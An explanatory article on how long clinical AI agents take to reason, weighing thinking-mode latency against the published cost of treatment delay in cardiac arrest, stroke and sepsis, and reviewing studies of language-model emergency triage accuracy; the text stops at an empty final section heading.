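# When a clinical AI agent should pause to think, and who bears the cost of the delay

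## What a clinical AI agent does while it thinks

A 61-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with an aching jaw and shortness of breath. A nurse enters her complaint and vital signs, and software reads them together with her medical record and proposes how urgently a doctor should see her. Suppose the software can answer in two seconds, or work through the case at length and answer in a minute. The slower answer may be better, but she goes untreated for that minute, and if she is having a heart attack, her condition is getting worse.

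A clinical AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes or proposes steps in patient care, such as ranking patients, ordering tests or raising alarms. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, describes agentic AI as AI that makes choices and acts on its own to reach goals. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported in December that Duke's cancer center was extending a telephone voice agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. The agent collects details from the caller and filters out requests that need no clinician. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share fell from 75% to 26%, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year. Yesil, a physician, adds that fewer calls do not prove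 that decisions are safer. A chemotherapy patient who mentions a slight fever may have a life-threatening infection, which the agent has to catch.

Triage means sorting patients by urgency so that the most urgent are seen first. Many emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 patients need a life-saving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing. Level 2 covers high-risk situations, new confusion, and severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Two or more is level 3, one is level 4, and none is level 5. Worrying vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2. Under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage is rating them as more urgent. The woman with the aching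 jaw probably belongs in level 2, and an agent that rates her level 3 may send her to the waiting room.

### Where the seconds go

Most clinical AI agents run on a large language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. In thinking mode, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, while in fast mode it answers directly. Because the model produces text at a measurable speed, anyone can estimate how long the reasoning will take. The figure that matters to the patient is latency, the time from when the evidence is available to when someone can act on the answer.

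The agent spends some of that time waiting for a processor. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives a simple formula in which a response takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as the work itself, where ρ is the fraction of time the processor is busy. By this formula, a response takes twice as long as the work at 50% load and ten times as long at 90%. *JS$^2$* (2026) describes agent systems in which queueing overtakes text generation as the main delay once enough requests arrive together. A hospital that runs its own server should therefore expect the slowest answers on its busiest nights.

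Next the model reads its input, which engineers call prefill. This is quick because the model can process many input tokens in parallel. Epoch AI, a research institute, timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off and estimated that the first word of output took 1.32 seconds to appear for an input of about 50,000 tokens, and 17.43 seconds for about 850,000. In its tests of four slightly older models, adding 10,000 tokens to an input of 100,000 increased the wait by between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds. Trimming a patient's record therefore saves little time unless the record is enormous.

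Generating output is slower than processing input, because the model produces tokens one at a time and each depends on the ones before it. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 91.0–98.6% of an agent's model time to this step, known as decoding. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), a study of model-serving workloads, response time rose in proportion to output length and barely changed with input length. In the eight customer-service episodes examined in *Exstill* (2026), a paper promoting a new chip, 86% of the output tokens were reasoning that nobody outside the system sees.

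An agent may also use tools to look up a laboratory result, query a drug database or search the medical literature, and in the usual design it stops until the result comes back. In *SPORK* (2026), tool use took 16% to 37% of total running time across three sets of non-medical tasks. On a web-browsing task the median wait was 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) supplies the pieces of an estimate that fits on the back of an envelope:

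$$T \approx \phi + \frac{n}{r} + \sum_i \ell_i k_i$$

Here φ is the time to the first token, *n* is the number of tokens the model writes, *r* is its speed in tokens per second, and each tool *i* takes ℓ seconds per call for *k* calls. For the woman with the aching jaw, take a 50,000-token record and Epoch AI's 1.3 seconds for φ. For *r*, take 60. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a benchmarking firm's page on a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, lists 55 to 69 tokens per second depending on the setting. With no tool calls and no queue beyond what those measurements already contain, the sum comes out like this:

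| Step | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Write 3,500 tokens of reasoning | – | 58.3 s |
| Write a 40-token answer | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Total | 2.0 s | 60.3 s |

The inputs come from two different models, so the totals don't describe a real product, but they are good enough to show what an operator controls. Changing the effort setting has little effect on speed but greatly changes the amount of reasoning. On the same set of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 13.1 million output tokens for Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort setting and 143.7 million at its highest.

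The formula requires a speed measured only after output begins, which is how Artificial Analysis defines it on a page for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Since November 3, 2026, however, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has defined speed over the whole request, including the initial wait, so using such a figure in the formula counts the wait twice. If the 55 to 69 tokens per second above include the wait, the totals in the table are slightly too high. "Time to first token" is also a poor guide for a reasoning model, whose first token may be the start of its reasoning. "Time to first answer token" includes the reasoning, but it leaves out the time needed to finish the answer, which matters if the nurse needs the complete answer before acting on it.

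An agent that works in several rounds spends time writing in each one. *Exstill* gives the example of a small model that takes two to three seconds to write a round of 1,000 tokens, and so half a minute for a case of fifteen rounds, not counting time for tools. At the 60 tokens per second in the table, those fifteen rounds would take a little over four minutes. When sixteen agents share a processor, it writes more tokens per second in total but each agent's round takes longer, so a vendor's throughput figure is a poor guide to how long one patient waits.

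A long run is not good evidence that an agent is doing useful work. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) traces the slowest requests mainly to agents that keep issuing calls after they have stopped making progress.

Some clinical software has almost no delay. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports that specialized models that predict a patient's risk from a series of measurements average under 4 milliseconds per patient. It compares them with its own language-model method, which ranked better on average but was far slower, mostly because it writes an explanation with each prediction. Part of a pause may therefore go toward producing an explanation that a clinician can read and check, which is a different benefit from a more accurate prediction.

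### Computing, waiting for facts, waiting for a person

When a clinical AI agent hasn't yet answered, it may be computing on facts it already has, waiting for a fact that nobody has collected, or waiting for a person to reply. These pauses look the same to a nurse watching the screen. People often call all of them "thinking time", but a remedy for one kind of pause does nothing for the others.

Computing longer on the same facts can correct an error of inference. The model may connect the jaw pain with the patient's diabetes and with an abnormal heart tracing from two years ago, both of which it missed when answering quickly. More computing cannot produce a blood result that does not exist. It also takes seconds to minutes, during which the facts become out of date. A blood pressure reading, for example, describes the patient at the moment the nurse took it.

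Waiting for new facts means sending blood to the laboratory, repeating a measurement or asking the patient another question. This pause lasts as long as the laboratory or the conversation takes, and a faster processor will not shorten it. It can help more than further reasoning would. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested ten language models on 1,000 cases, first with all the information supplied at the start. The models then had to gather it themselves by questioning a simulated patient and requesting tests, over at most sixteen turns. Diagnostic success fell by about 20% on average when they did so, and by more for rare diseases. Long and colleagues also recorded what share of the relevant facts each model uncovered, and found that skill at reasoning did not always go with skill at gathering facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 models diagnosed well from relatively few facts,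 while Qwen2.5 models collected more and diagnosed worse.

But more facts do not help a model that fails to use them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) had six models rate a patient's urgency at five points in a conversation with a triage nurse, starting with the exchange about the main complaint. Their triage did not improve as they saw more of the conversation. The other study tested diagnosis, not urgency, so the two results do not contradict each other. Before a hospital makes patients wait for a new result, it would still want to see that its own agent changes its rating for good reason when such a result arrives.

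Waiting for a person brings in someone who can look at the patient and has the authority to act. AJMC (2026) describes a live demonstration of Kathy, a voice agent for cancer clinics, in which the caller mentioned vomiting and the agent immediately passed the call to a nurse. The handover was instant because a nurse was available. On a busy Monday morning, the length of this pause depends on staffing, and unlike a pause for computing, it takes a nurse away from another patient. The Duke agent addresses the same shortage by keeping routine calls out of the nurses' queue.

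An agent can reason while it waits for a result. If a blood test takes forty minutes, an agent that reasons for one minute while the sample is in the laboratory adds no delay. The agent has to be deliberately designed to do this, because in the standard loop that *SPORK* describes, the model reasons, calls a tool and waits for the result before it resumes, so the reasoning time is added to the waiting time.

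### What makes an answer late

A deadline is the time after which an answer loses some or all of its value. Engineers distinguish three types by the consequences of missing them.

- A **hard** deadline is one that the system must never miss, because a miss counts as a failure of the whole system. When the heart does not beat by itself, a pacemaker has to deliver its pulse within a set interval, and a patient who depends on the device may collapse if it does not.
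- With a **firm** deadline, a late answer is worthless but an occasional miss is tolerable. An agent's suggested triage level is of no use to a nurse who has already assigned one, and the nurse has lost only the suggestion.
- With a **soft** deadline, the answer keeps some value and loses more of it as time passes. Advice to start antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is still worth having when it comes late, though worth less than it was.

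A real-time system meets its deadlines predictably, but it need not be fast. If one agent answers in 2 seconds 95% of the time and in 70 seconds the other 5%, and a second agent always takes 20 seconds, the first is much faster on average, at 5.4 seconds. But only the second reliably meets a 30-second deadline.

This is why the slow tail in *SPORK*'s browsing task deserves more attention than its median. If one call in twenty takes at least 70 seconds and an agent makes five independent calls, the chance that at least one is that slow is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A hospital's own databases may perform much better than the open web, but someone has to measure them under load and look at the slowest few percent of answers. Someone also has to choose a fallback action, the preset step the system takes when no valid answer arrives in time.

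### Alarms, alerts and how often they are right

Many clinical agents monitor patients continuously and issue an alarm or alert only when something seems wrong. An alarm is a signal that calls for immediate attention, such as the tone from a bedside monitor when a patient's oxygen level drops. An alert is a message, usually in the record system, that warns of a risk or possible mistake, such as an interaction between two prescribed drugs. Hospitals use these terms differently, and some systems combine the two, for example by sending a sepsis warning to a nurse's phone with a sound.

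Either one can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of real events it detects, and its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on a general ward develop sepsis, and a system raises an alarm for 90 patients, 18 of whom have it. Its sensitivity is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its positive predictive value is 18 out of 90, or 20%. A nurse who answers every alarm therefore finds no sepsis four times out of five. Enough false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings.

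Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same system is used in an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and it errs at the same rates, it will detect 180 real cases and raise about 59 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of roughly 75%. A hospital that relies on this figure when installing the system on its general ward will get mostly false alarms, even though the sensitivity is the same.

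## What a delay costs the patient

For the woman with the aching jaw, thinking mode took 58 seconds longer than fast mode. Whether that is a long time depends on how quickly she is getting worse. The expected harm from each further second, minute or hour before someone acts differs enormously between conditions.

### Drawing the curve

A cost-of-delay curve plots expected harm against time. It should measure harm by an outcome that patients care about, such as death or lasting disability. Saver (2006), in *Time Is Brain – Quantified*, estimated that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute, but that figure doesn't show how many patients will be unable to walk.

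The clock also needs a starting point. Arrival, first suspicion and diagnosis can be hours apart, and studies that start from different moments give slopes that don't compare directly. If *H*(*t*) is the probability of a bad outcome when treatment comes at time *t*, a pause of length *d* costs

$$C = p\,[H(t+d) - H(t)]$$

where *p* is the probability that the patient has the condition at all. On a ward where one sepsis alarm in five is real, *p* is 0.2, and delay costs a fifth of what it would cost if every alarm were real. The formula leaves out whatever the pause gains, which a stopping rule has to set against this cost.

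The shape of the curve relating delay to harm matters as much as its average slope. Each second of delay does harm where the curve is steep, but a pause does little harm where it is flat. Harm can also stay level until some moment, such as the closing of a treatment window, and then jump.

Studies may report the increase in risk from a delay in relative or absolute terms, and the two are easy to confuse. If mortality rises from 4% to 5%, the absolute increase is one percentage point and the relative increase is 25%. Many medical studies report odds ratios, a relative measure that compares the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors). A hospital needs the absolute change to work out how many patients a delay harms.

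### Cardiac arrest

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood. An electric shock can restore a working rhythm. According to the usual estimates, given in *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Ruiz de Gauna, Irusta and colleagues, 2014), survival after a witnessed collapse falls by 10–12% for every minute without a shock, but by only 3–4% a minute if the patient gets cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which includes chest compressions.

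These figures are plain percentages, which could mean either percentage points or relative losses, and the two readings soon diverge. Starting from 50% survival, a loss of 10 percentage points a minute leaves no survivors after five minutes, while a relative loss of 10% a minute leaves about 30%. Survival falls quickly under either reading. Chest compressions rarely end the fibrillation, but they slow the decline to about a third of the rate without them.

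### The defibrillator's own pause

An automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall of an airport or gym, reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest, determines whether a shock would help, and gives a bystander spoken instructions for the remaining steps. Its analysis delays care, and engineers have spent about thirty years trying to shorten that delay.

Chest compressions disturb the signal the device reads. Sometimes the disturbance resembles a regular heartbeat and hides the fibrillation. At other times it looks fast and chaotic, and the device may advise a shock that cannot help. Ruiz de Gauna and colleagues cite two tests of devices analyzing the rhythm during compressions. Sensitivity, the share of rhythms needing a shock that the device correctly detects, was 58.4% in one and 81.5% in the other; the American Heart Association's goal is above 90%. Specificity,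 the share of rhythms needing no shock that the device correctly leaves alone, was 90.8% and 67.2%, against a goal of above 95%. The device therefore tells the rescuer to stop compressions, and in commercial models the analysis alone then takes between 5.2 and 28.4 seconds.

The size of this harm is less settled than it first appears. *Quality of basic life support* (Müller, Poenicke and colleagues, 2015) cites a study by Cheskes and colleagues in which each extra five seconds of pause around the shock was associated with 14% lower survival to hospital discharge, and each extra five seconds of pause before the shock with 18% lower survival. These are relative changes, so a 14% fall is a loss of 4.2 percentage points if 30% of patients would otherwise survive, but only 1.4 points if 10% would.

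Gundersen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2009), in *Development of the probability of return of spontaneous circulation*, found a slower decline. They studied 911 pauses from 134 patients and measured the coarseness of the electrical signal every two seconds, since a coarser signal predicts that a shock is more likely to restart the circulation. The estimated chance fell from 12.6% at three seconds to 9.7% at 27 seconds, a relative loss of 23%. The decline was steady, and they traced the sharp fall that an earlier analysis had shown in the first five seconds to a statistical error. They concluded that a couple of seconds for reading a clean signal may be acceptable.

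The outcomes differ, since one study counted survivors and the other inferred the chance of a restart from the signal. Even so, 14% per five seconds seems too large an effect for a single pause. Compounded over 30 seconds, it would remove 60% of a patient's chance of survival, far more than the estimate for a whole minute with neither shock nor compressions. Pauses recur with every shock, which explains some of the gap. Long pauses may also be more common when the crew is inexperienced or the arrest is difficult, and those patients would do worse anyway. The slower decline looks like the better guide to how much harm a few seconds of analysis do.

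Müller and colleagues tested eight defibrillator models on a manikin, with a trained rescuer who waited for each spoken prompt to finish and followed it. In the fibrillation scenario, the analysis took 7 to 15 seconds, but the pause around the shock lasted 12 to 46 seconds. The analysis took up roughly a third of the pause in all but one model, so a faster algorithm alone would have left most of the delay in place. Much of the remaining time was spent on prompts and on charging, during which some models did not allow compressions. When the rescuer acted as early as possible instead of waiting for the prompts to finish, the pause fell to between 1 and 19 seconds.

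Designers have also tried to avoid stopping compressions for the analysis. Early filters used a second measurement, such as the depth or force of each compression, to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Most detected over 90% of shockable rhythms, but specificity rarely passed 85%, which meant too many false shock decisions. Another algorithm decides in under five seconds, fast enough to run while compressions are already paused for the rescuer to give breaths.

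Newer detectors are much better. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Menant, Debaty and colleagues, 2025) cites two field tests of reading the heart rhythm during compressions, with sensitivities of 95.4% and 91.4% and specificities of at least 97.5%. In one test, the median pause before the shock was 8 seconds, compared with 22 seconds in comparison cases. Three of the paper's five authors report financial ties to defibrillator manufacturers, though the field tests were separate studies.

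Reading the heart rhythm during compressions would also ease the tradeoff in how often to check it. Under guidelines in place since 2005, rescuers stop compressions every two minutes for an analysis. Checking more often would interrupt blood flow more, but checking less often would leave recurring fibrillation untreated for longer. Menant and colleagues cite a finding that 82% of recurrences happen within a minute of the shock, and estimate that continuous reading would cut the time in fibrillation from 72 seconds per cycle to between 7 and 17 seconds.

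There is little evidence that the seconds saved improve survival. In one of the field tests, survival improved only in a subgroup. In *Superior-head automated external defibrillator placement during single-rescuer cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), putting the device above the patient's head shortened the time to the first shock by 15 to 26 seconds in simulation. In records of 213 real arrests, the estimated saving was about 25 seconds, though the data were also compatible with no saving, and patient outcomes did not differ. A sample that small could easily miss a modest gain in survival.

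### Stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, can restore the flow, but it can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. Hospitals rush because treatment helps less the longer it is delayed, but doctors still scan the brain first to check for bleeding.

Emberson and colleagues (2014) pooled the individual records of 6,756 patients from nine randomized trials of alteplase and counted those who had little or no disability three to six months later.

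| Time from onset to treatment | Good outcome with alteplase | Good outcome without | Absolute benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 9.8 points |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 5.2 points |
| Over 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 2.0 points |

Only the difference between the treated and comparison columns shows the drug's benefit shrinking with time. Patients who got the drug after three to four and a half hours did slightly better than those who got it sooner, but patients in the comparison group who entered the trials later also did better, probably because their strokes were milder.

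The benefit of alteplase declines gradually, and beyond 4.5 hours it is too small to distinguish reliably from none. Treatment rules, however, impose a sharp cutoff. If a hospital stops giving alteplase at 4.5 hours unless advanced imaging shows brain tissue worth saving, a ten-minute pause does little harm at two hours, but at four hours and 25 minutes it may mean the patient doesn't get the drug at all.

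### Sepsis by the hour

Sepsis is usually slower. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, the circulation fails too. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, 2017) studied 35,000 patients from 21 emergency departments in Northern California, all of whom received antibiotics within six hours of registering. After adjustment for severity, each hour of delay raised the odds of death by 9%. Each hour added 0.3 percentage points to mortality in sepsis, 0.4 in severe sepsis and 1.8 in septic shock. Overall death rates in the three groups were 3.9%, 8.8% and 26.0%. The study used older categories, and its mildest group, which had no sign of organ failure, would not count as sepsis under the current definition.

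Dividing the slopes by 60 gives a rough price for the minute that an agent might spend thinking.

| Condition | Published slope | Effect of one minute's delay per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation, no compressions | Survival down 10–12% a minute | 300–360 more deaths |
| Ventricular fibrillation, with compressions | Survival down 3–4% a minute | 90–120 more deaths |
| Stroke treatable with alteplase | Good outcomes down about 3 points an hour | 5 fewer good outcomes |
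| Septic shock | Deaths up 1.8 points an hour | 3 more deaths |
| Severe sepsis | Deaths up 0.4 points an hour | 0.7 more deaths |
| Sepsis without organ failure | Deaths up 0.3 points an hour | 0.5 more deaths |

The first two rows assume that 30% of patients would survive with a prompt shock and that the percentages are relative. The stroke row assumes that typical patients in the first two time bands were an hour and a half apart. All the rows assume that treatment waits for the agent. If the nurse who gives the antibiotic is busy for the next ten minutes anyway, a minute of computing doesn't delay the dose.

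An older estimate for septic shock is much higher. *Sepsis Stewardship* cites a 2006 study by Kumar of 2,154 patients, in which each hour of delay lowered survival by an average of 7.6%. As Liu and colleagues note, half of those patients waited six hours or more after their blood pressure fell, and 56.2% died, so the estimate comes from a time when care was less aggressive.

Researchers have also looked for a point after which the risk of death rises faster. *What's New in Paediatric Sepsis* reproduces hourly figures from almost 18,000 adults. Compared with treatment in the first hour, the odds ratio for death was 1.07 in the second hour, 1.24 in the fifth and 1.47 in the sixth. The jump between the fifth and sixth hours may be noise, since their ranges of uncertainty overlap. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (2026), an analysis of 15,317 patients,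 risk rose more noticeably after about three hours. Neither result locates such a point precisely enough to set a deadline.

### When doctors treat the sickest first

These sepsis slopes come from ordinary care, in which doctors hurry to the patients who look worst, so unadjusted death rates can make waiting look safer. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments* covers 1,559 patients in Norway. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 13.6% died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours. The crude figures in Liu's study show a similar pattern, with the most deaths among patients who got antibiotics in the first hour. Statistical adjustment can correct for what is in the record, such as blood pressure, but the record may not include a doctor's impression that a patient looks terrible.

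This bias hides the cost of delay, but other biases exaggerate it. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, examined 49,331 patients in New York State. The odds of death rose by 4% for each hour before antibiotics. Mortality was about 3 percentage points higher when a hospital finished its initial bundle of tests and antibiotics at six hours than when it finished within the first hour. But the odds also rose by 4% for each hour before staff took a blood culture, which is a diagnostic test and not a treatment. Late cultures may be more common in overcrowded departments, or with patients whose illness is hard to recognize. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong to explain their main result: at least twice as common among patients whose care took an hour longer, and able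 to multiply the odds of death by more than 1.35. In *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, an analysis of 2,215 patients, the adjusted odds of death did not rise with delay.

Randomization avoids the problem because chance decides who waits. *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis* describes the design of the largest such trial, PHANTASi, which was run in the Netherlands. It assigned 2,672 patients with suspected sepsis to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or after arrival, a median difference of 96 minutes. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international treatment guideline, reports a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.24). A second trial, with 872 patients, brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes and was also inconclusive, with a relative risk of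 0.81 (0.48 to 1.39).

These trials do not refute the hourly estimates. Liu's slopes for patients without shock imply that 96 minutes would change mortality by about half a percentage point. About 8% of PHANTASi's patients died, so its relative risk of 0.95 corresponds to roughly 0.4 points. That is close to the observational estimate, but the trial was far too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. Neither trial provides much evidence about septic shock, since most of the patients did not have it.

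### Permission to investigate

The 2026 edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* lists 46 of its 129 statements as new. The time windows for antibiotics are unchanged from 2021.

| Patient | Recommended timing of antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Septic shock, even if only possible | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
| Probable or definite sepsis without shock | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
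| Possible sepsis without shock | Rapid investigation, then antibiotics within 3 hours of first suspicion if concern persists |
| Infection unlikely, no shock | Hold antibiotics and monitor closely |

In the third row, clinicians officially have time to deliberate. Prescott and colleagues justify this by noting that 10–30% of patients who start treatment for sepsis turn out to have something other than a bacterial infection. Unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Clinicians may use the time to take a fuller history, examine the patient again and run tests, but they should give antibiotics as soon as a bacterial infection seems the most likely cause, even if two hours remain.

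The guideline grades the evidence behind all four rows as very low in certainty. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) also call for antibiotics as soon as possible but suggest against a one-hour target. This suggestion is based on 11 observational studies in which treatment within an hour was associated with 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 57 fewer to 16 more.

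Evidence that the pause is safe for low-risk patients is encouraging but incomplete. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) used two AI models to sort 34,087 patients by their risk of sepsis and of shock. At the main site, 14.7% of patients with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock went on to meet the definition of sepsis, yet 75.7% received antibiotics. Waiting three hours or more for antibiotics made no detectable difference to these patients' mortality (odds ratio 1.03). The odds ratio for waiting more than one hour was 2.15 (interval 0.79 to 5.84), which is not statistically significant. But only four of the patients who got antibiotics within the hour died, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out harm. Among patients at the main site with probable sepsis, waiting more than an hour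 was associated with higher mortality even when shock was unlikely.

The windows also leave out any delay before someone suspects or recognizes sepsis, because the clock starts only then. If an agent takes an extra half hour to raise the suspicion, the hospital can still meet the three-hour window even though the patient has waited three and a half hours.

The allowance also does not apply everywhere. Prescott and colleagues cite an expert panel's advice for hospitals that cannot readily get the laboratory tests or scans that might rule out infection. If concern about infection persists, the panel recommends giving antibiotics without delay.

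## What longer thinking adds in triage and diagnosis

To measure what longer thinking adds, a hospital has to run the same model on the same patients with and without thinking mode, sort the errors by their likely effect on the patient, and time every answer. A vendor's report that its triage agent is 85% accurate in thinking mode isn't enough, because the same model might have scored 84% in two seconds without it.

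### The comparison a buyer needs

Testing both modes on the same patients matters because thinking can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose that only one mode is right for 100 of 1,000 patients, thinking mode for 60 of them and fast mode for the other 40. Thinking has corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, a net gain of two percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, divides the square of the difference between 60 and 40 by the number of disagreements, which gives 20²/100 = 4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, so 1,000 patients are only just enough to detect a gain of this size. If one patient in a hundred belongs in level 1, the sample includes ten of them, far too few to show whether thinking helps the sickest patients.

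A single accuracy figure also treats all errors alike. Under-triage can leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room, while over-triage takes a bed and a doctor's time from someone else. The gain from thinking, per patient, is

$$G = h_u\,(u_F - u_T) + h_o\,(o_F - o_T)$$

where *u* and *o* are the shares of patients the agent under-triages and over-triages, *F* and *T* stand for fast and thinking mode, and *h* is the expected harm from one error of each kind. If thinking cuts over-triage by three points and raises under-triage by one, accuracy improves by two points. But *G* is negative whenever a missed emergency does more than three times the harm of a false one.

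The choice of test cases matters too, because thinking mode has nothing to correct in easy ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 purpose-written cases, including borderline presentations and atypical ones with misleading cues. A hospital could add cases based on its own past mistakes. It should also run each case several times, because a model's answers vary between runs, and two fast-mode runs may differ nearly as much as a fast-mode run and a thinking-mode run.

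### Two modes of GPT-5 on 39,375 patients

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) came close to this comparison. It tested seven language models, including GPT-5's Thinking and Instant modes, on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and had to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient needed admission. Physicians had rated every patient on arrival, and their ratings served as the reference.

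The main score was the quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the share of patients whom the physician put in level *i* and the model put in level *j*. *E* is the share expected if the physician and the model rated independently but each used the levels as often as they actually did. A miss by one level counts 1, a miss by two counts 4, and a miss by four counts 16. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. A model that put everyone in level 3 would match the physicians on every patient they put in level 3 but still score 0, because its ratings wouldn't distinguish sicker patients from less sick ones.

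| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 92.4% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 96.2% |

The paper's abstract credits Claude Sonnet 4 with about 0.467 as well, but the detailed results put it at 0.402.

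Thinking raised GPT-5's kappa, which measures overall agreement with the physicians' ratings, by 0.082, but it matched their exact level slightly less often. This contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that thinking mode did better on every metric. The choice of model mattered more than the mode. Switching from GPT-5 Thinking to DeepSeek would have raised kappa by 0.209, about two and a half times the gain from switching from Instant to Thinking.

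DeepSeek's lead shrinks when unusable answers count as failures. Nedos and colleagues left out replies that broke the required format or named a clinic that did not exist, and DeepSeek produced the most of these. With those replies counted as failures, DeepSeek matched the physicians on about 54% of all 39,375 patients. In a working department, an unusable answer sends the case to the fallback action, so a buyer should include such answers in the score.

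Both GPT-5 modes were weak at identifying admissions. Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Thinking did better, but its errors still leaned towards missed admissions, which Nedos and colleagues call dangerous. The strength of that lean is less clear, because their paper elsewhere lists Thinking among the more balanced models. Its McNemar value was 749, against 6,162 for Qwen, which erred heavily towards unnecessary admissions. With almost 40,000 patients, a moderate imbalance is enough to produce a value of several hundred.

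GPT-5 tended to over-triage patients in both modes, slightly more when thinking. The same mode could therefore overestimate patients' urgency at triage and still send too many of them home. A hospital that checked only one of these decisions would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Only the physicians could see the patients, so some of their disagreements with the models may reflect what the record left out. The study did not check afterwards whose rating was right. It also reports no response times, so it does not show how much extra time GPT-5 needed for its improvement.

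### What newer models get wrong

All seven models date from 2025, and later models have done much better on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison of three newer systems on respiratory scenarios, with 150 answers from each.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
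|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.89 | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.84 | 13.3% | 22% |

Some of the jump from the Greek scores must come from the cases, since written scenarios include the information a reader needs, which hurried hospital notes may leave out. The table is more useful as a warning that a high kappa doesn't rule out frequent under-triage. Grok 4.1 scored 0.84, which counts as almost perfect on the scale that Nedos and colleagues use, but it under-triaged more than one in five high-risk patients.

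These scores have no fast-mode comparison. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) is closer to what a buyer needs. It tests frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5 at several reasoning settings and counts missed emergencies separately from false ones. The number of emergencies a model can miss, however, depends on how an emergency is defined. Physicians were sure that 192 of the paper's case variants needed an emergency department at once. For another 448, they agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours would be enough. Counting those 448 as emergencies more than triples the number of cases a model can under-triage. A hospital comparing two modes therefore has to choose its definition before it looks at the results.

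### A few seconds per question

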